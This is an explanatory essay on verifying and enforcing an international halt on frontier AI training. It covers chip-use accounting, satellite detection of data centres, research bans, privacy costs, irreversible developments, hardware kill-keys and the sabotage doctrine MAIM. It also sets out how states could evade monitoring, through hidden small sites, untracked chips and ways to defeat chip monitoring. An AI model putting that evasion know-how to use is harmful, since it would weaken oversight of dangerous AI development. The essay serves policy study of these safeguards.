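The operator of a registered data centre can still break the rules, so inspectors need an account of how its chips were used. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 295,000 of them, the remaining 5,000 are less than 2% of the total, but at full speed they amount to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. With a gap of that size every month, the operator could complete a training run banned under the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in two and a half months. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would take 19 years. Inspectors would therefore need nearly perfect accounting to enforce the lower limit, but not the higher one.

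To check the operator's account, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work in a separate data centre that both sides trust. They could also record the data passing between chips, or measure the site's power use, and compare the results with what the operator declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include such methods among six largely independent layers of verification:

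- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

States could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with little preparation. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Inspectors would learn more from the three technical layers, but Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around them until engineers have done much more work.

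A simpler measure might be ready sooner. Inspectors could restrict the data flowing into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe a secure processor that engineers could fit beside existing chips to monitor them. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and perhaps another year to mass-produce and install.

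Until such devices exist, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator could turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would be reliable but very expensive, because the owner would lose the income from permitted work.

### What could stay hidden

All of this applies only to data centres that inspectors know about. The table lists sites of different sizes, as described by Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long each would take to complete a training run at full speed.

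| H100s at the site | What a satellite would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Something that fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre drawing more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw at least a tenth of a megawatt, but so do many ordinary businesses.

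A site too small for satellites to detect would have difficulty reaching 10²⁶ FLOP but could pass 10²⁴ within days or weeks. MIRI's cautious limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore much harder to police.

These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sales records help a little. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (counted in H100-equivalents) to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those presumably belong to small firms with nothing to hide, but 1% of the million would be enough for a 10,000-chip site.

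The estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may see more. Informants could also reveal a large site, since people have to build, supply and run it. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 senators passed a bill to give 10% to 30% of the resulting fines to people who report illegal chip exports. An international agreement could offer similar rewards, and asylum for informants and their families.

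### Why a limit on compute also needs a limit on research

Even a complete register of large data centres would lose its value if small ones became dangerous. Estimates of how fast compute needs fall range from threefold to 60-fold a year. After a hundredfold fall, a model that once needed 10,000 chips needs only 100, and its developer can hide from satellites by moving from a building to a container. The table's second column shows how long a hundredfold fall takes if research continues freely, and the others show how long it takes if a ban slows progress to a half or a tenth of its former speed.

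| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until it has fallen a hundredfold | At half the speed | At a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 | 42 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 |

The last column is optimistic. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Progress might fall by less than effort, because the people who carry on may be unusually able or have government backing. If progress continued at half its previous speed, a compute limit could outlast Plan A's five-year pause only if compute needs had been falling by a factor of about six or less each year before the ban. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, which would require a very effective ban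 on research.

Such a ban would be hard to verify by monitoring chips alone. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so researchers could develop many such methods without using any registered chips. However, methods that work well in small experiments often fail in large models, and researchers need a bigger cluster to test them at that scale. Inspectors could catch some violations at that stage by reviewing the code of large training runs for methods that were unknown before the ban.

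Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or discourage violations. Many are ordinary investigative methods aimed at secret projects. Governments would protect whistleblowers, watch hiring and chip rentals, and interview researchers. An international judge acceptable to the host country could approve search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspections anywhere in a member state at short notice, although no state has ever asked for one.

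Known AI companies would face closer supervision. They might have to register research plans, submit papers before publication and accept full-time auditors, which American nuclear power stations have had since 1978. Scher proposes having AI systems read the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets if the systems were reliable. Monitors could also check what people ask AI models to do, to make sure the models were not doing forbidden research.

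This plan is manageable partly because few people can advance frontier AI, probably tens of thousands at most. A secret project would have trouble recruiting several of the best unnoticed. But that advantage could soon disappear. If AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only some chips and a copy of a capable model, and fewer people could be interviewed or inform on it. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem for this reason.

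### Privacy, science and state secrets

Tracking researchers intrudes on private life far more than tracking chips does. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work devices, sting operations and lie detectors, though scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

Screening would also flag many innocent people. Suppose that 20 out of 20,000 researchers work on a secret project, and that a test catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent. The test would flag 16 guilty people and about 1,000 innocent ones. Investigators might accept that if they would only talk to the people flagged, but in a country that would arrest them, the test would be a tool of repression. Scher warns that governments could use several of his measures against political opponents.

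How much the ban would harm science depends on what it covers, which Scher leaves open. A method that lets a hospital train its own model cheaply may also let someone else train a dangerous one. A ban narrow enough to permit the hospital's work would also let the method spread, but a broad one would stop useful research far from the frontier. Inspectors would have to enforce the limits governments set, and researchers might avoid any work close to them.

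Military secrets may be the bigger obstacle to agreement. The armed forces of both countries may have AI chips at sites closed to foreigners, and each government would suspect the other of hiding forbidden work there. Automated checks could help by reporting only whether a site was complying. During the Cold War, the Americans and Soviets eventually accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. But AI inspections could give away more, because an inspector who saw a model's code could learn much of what makes it valuable, while counting warheads reveals little about how to build them.

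### How the option to stop could disappear

Governments that reject a halt today may want one later. In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) examines what could make a later halt impossible. He works at MIRI and assumes a system much like MIRI's. He sorts 15 developments by how hard they would be to reverse, and the table groups the main ones.

| Difficulty of reversal | Developments |
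|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need much less training compute; a catastrophically dangerous model, even one that its developer never releases |
| Difficult | Large numbers of untracked chips; chipmaking in many more places; training spread across small sites; public dependence on AI; more states with the power to block a deal |
| Possible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

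A dangerous model appears in the first row because nobody can prove that they have deleted it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips everywhere, so Barnett wants governments to halt development before anybody trains one. He also counts as dangerous any model that could build a dangerous successor. The leading laboratories are trying to automate their own research, so there may be little time left to stop before such a model exists.

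Barnett recommends five measures that would keep the option open without requiring anybody to stop:

1. Track existing chips, and encourage smaller users to rent computing power instead of buying hardware.
2. Keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places.
3. Pay for research on devices that monitor how chips are used, and test whether they withstand a hostile state.
4. Require companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips.
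5. Begin exchanging information with China.

American policy has made the most progress on the first two measures, for reasons unrelated to a halt. The second may partly defeat itself, because export controls give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that outsiders cannot monitor. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have promised each other would be a small start on the fifth. Barnett also concedes that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, so governments have reason to act early but cannot know whether they are already too late.

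### Whether enforcement would come in time

After monitors found a violation, the other states might have very little time to stop it. In Gan's model, a halted leader has a year at first and much less later. A single large training run could finish in less than two weeks.

The mildest response, withholding the benefits of membership, would be quick and might persuade a small state that had joined for the money to comply. A state that expected its own AI to bring it far greater wealth or power would have little reason to comply, and a nuclear power with its own AI industry would hardly be affected.

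Trade sanctions usually need years to change a government's policy, if they change it at all. Chip sanctions can work sooner, but only before the chips arrive. The few chip suppliers could stop a small state that still had to equip a data centre, and members could cut off any computing power it rented abroad. Neither step would do much against China, which has chips and factories of its own.

A faster method would be to give the members joint control over one another's data centres. Finke describes proposals in which each state holds a key that the others' AI hardware needs to run, and can stop their development by withholding it. In principle this would work within hours against a small state or a nuclear power, without military force. But the nuclear power would have to install the system itself, knowing that a rival could switch off much of its economy during an unrelated dispute.

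Baker and colleagues suggest using shared keys, so that several parties would have to approve any enforcement action. That would reduce the danger of abuse, but an accused state that held a key could refuse. Shared keys would also not affect hidden chips that lacked the mechanism, and engineers have not yet built hardware that both sides could trust for this purpose. Finke thinks that without shared keys, little besides reputation would hold the great powers to the agreement.

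A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without the rival's consent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, if one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, fearing that the country would either control the system or lose control of it.

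Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps in which rivals first spy on an AI developer, then secretly sabotage its training runs. If that fails, they openly attack data centres or power stations with cyberweapons. They might then bomb these facilities, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The proposal does not depend on a treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers a regime of mutual sabotage a possible default, and adds destroying chip supply chains as one of the most extreme steps.

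Sabotage would probably work best against a small state with one known data centre and weak computer security. It might only delay a nuclear power's project, since the developer could have copies of its model elsewhere. The attackers would also need to have found the project and broken in before the crisis began.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a developer may not realise that somebody has sabotaged one. This helps the saboteur, but a developer who blames a software fault does not learn that racing brings punishment. To deter anyone, attacks must be visible or at least widely suspected, and then the victim may retaliate. A government that expects sabotage may also blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

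A government could destroy a large data centre within a day of deciding to bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no defence can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long. A nuclear power's data centres would be as exposed as those of a small state without powerful allies, but attacking them might start a nuclear war. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

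To reduce the danger of war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. These precautions are sensible, but they require much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to do without. Two governments may also disagree about when a project becomes intolerable, particularly if AI improves gradually and no single training run looks decisive. A government that expected to lose its data centres might strike first, or hurry to finish its project before the attack.

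Barnett thinks that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would also be willing to punish a violator. That seems plausible when the violator is weak. If the violator has nuclear weapons, though, leaders would have to fear its AI project more than a nuclear war and be fairly sure that the evidence of a violation was correct.

Making breakouts slower is the safer way to help enforcement. Scher and colleagues note that if states dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, so even sanctions might have time to work. They decided against this because the world would also lose the use of today's AI. Forethought's proposal to freeze the number of chips is milder, but a cheater would keep all the chips it already had.
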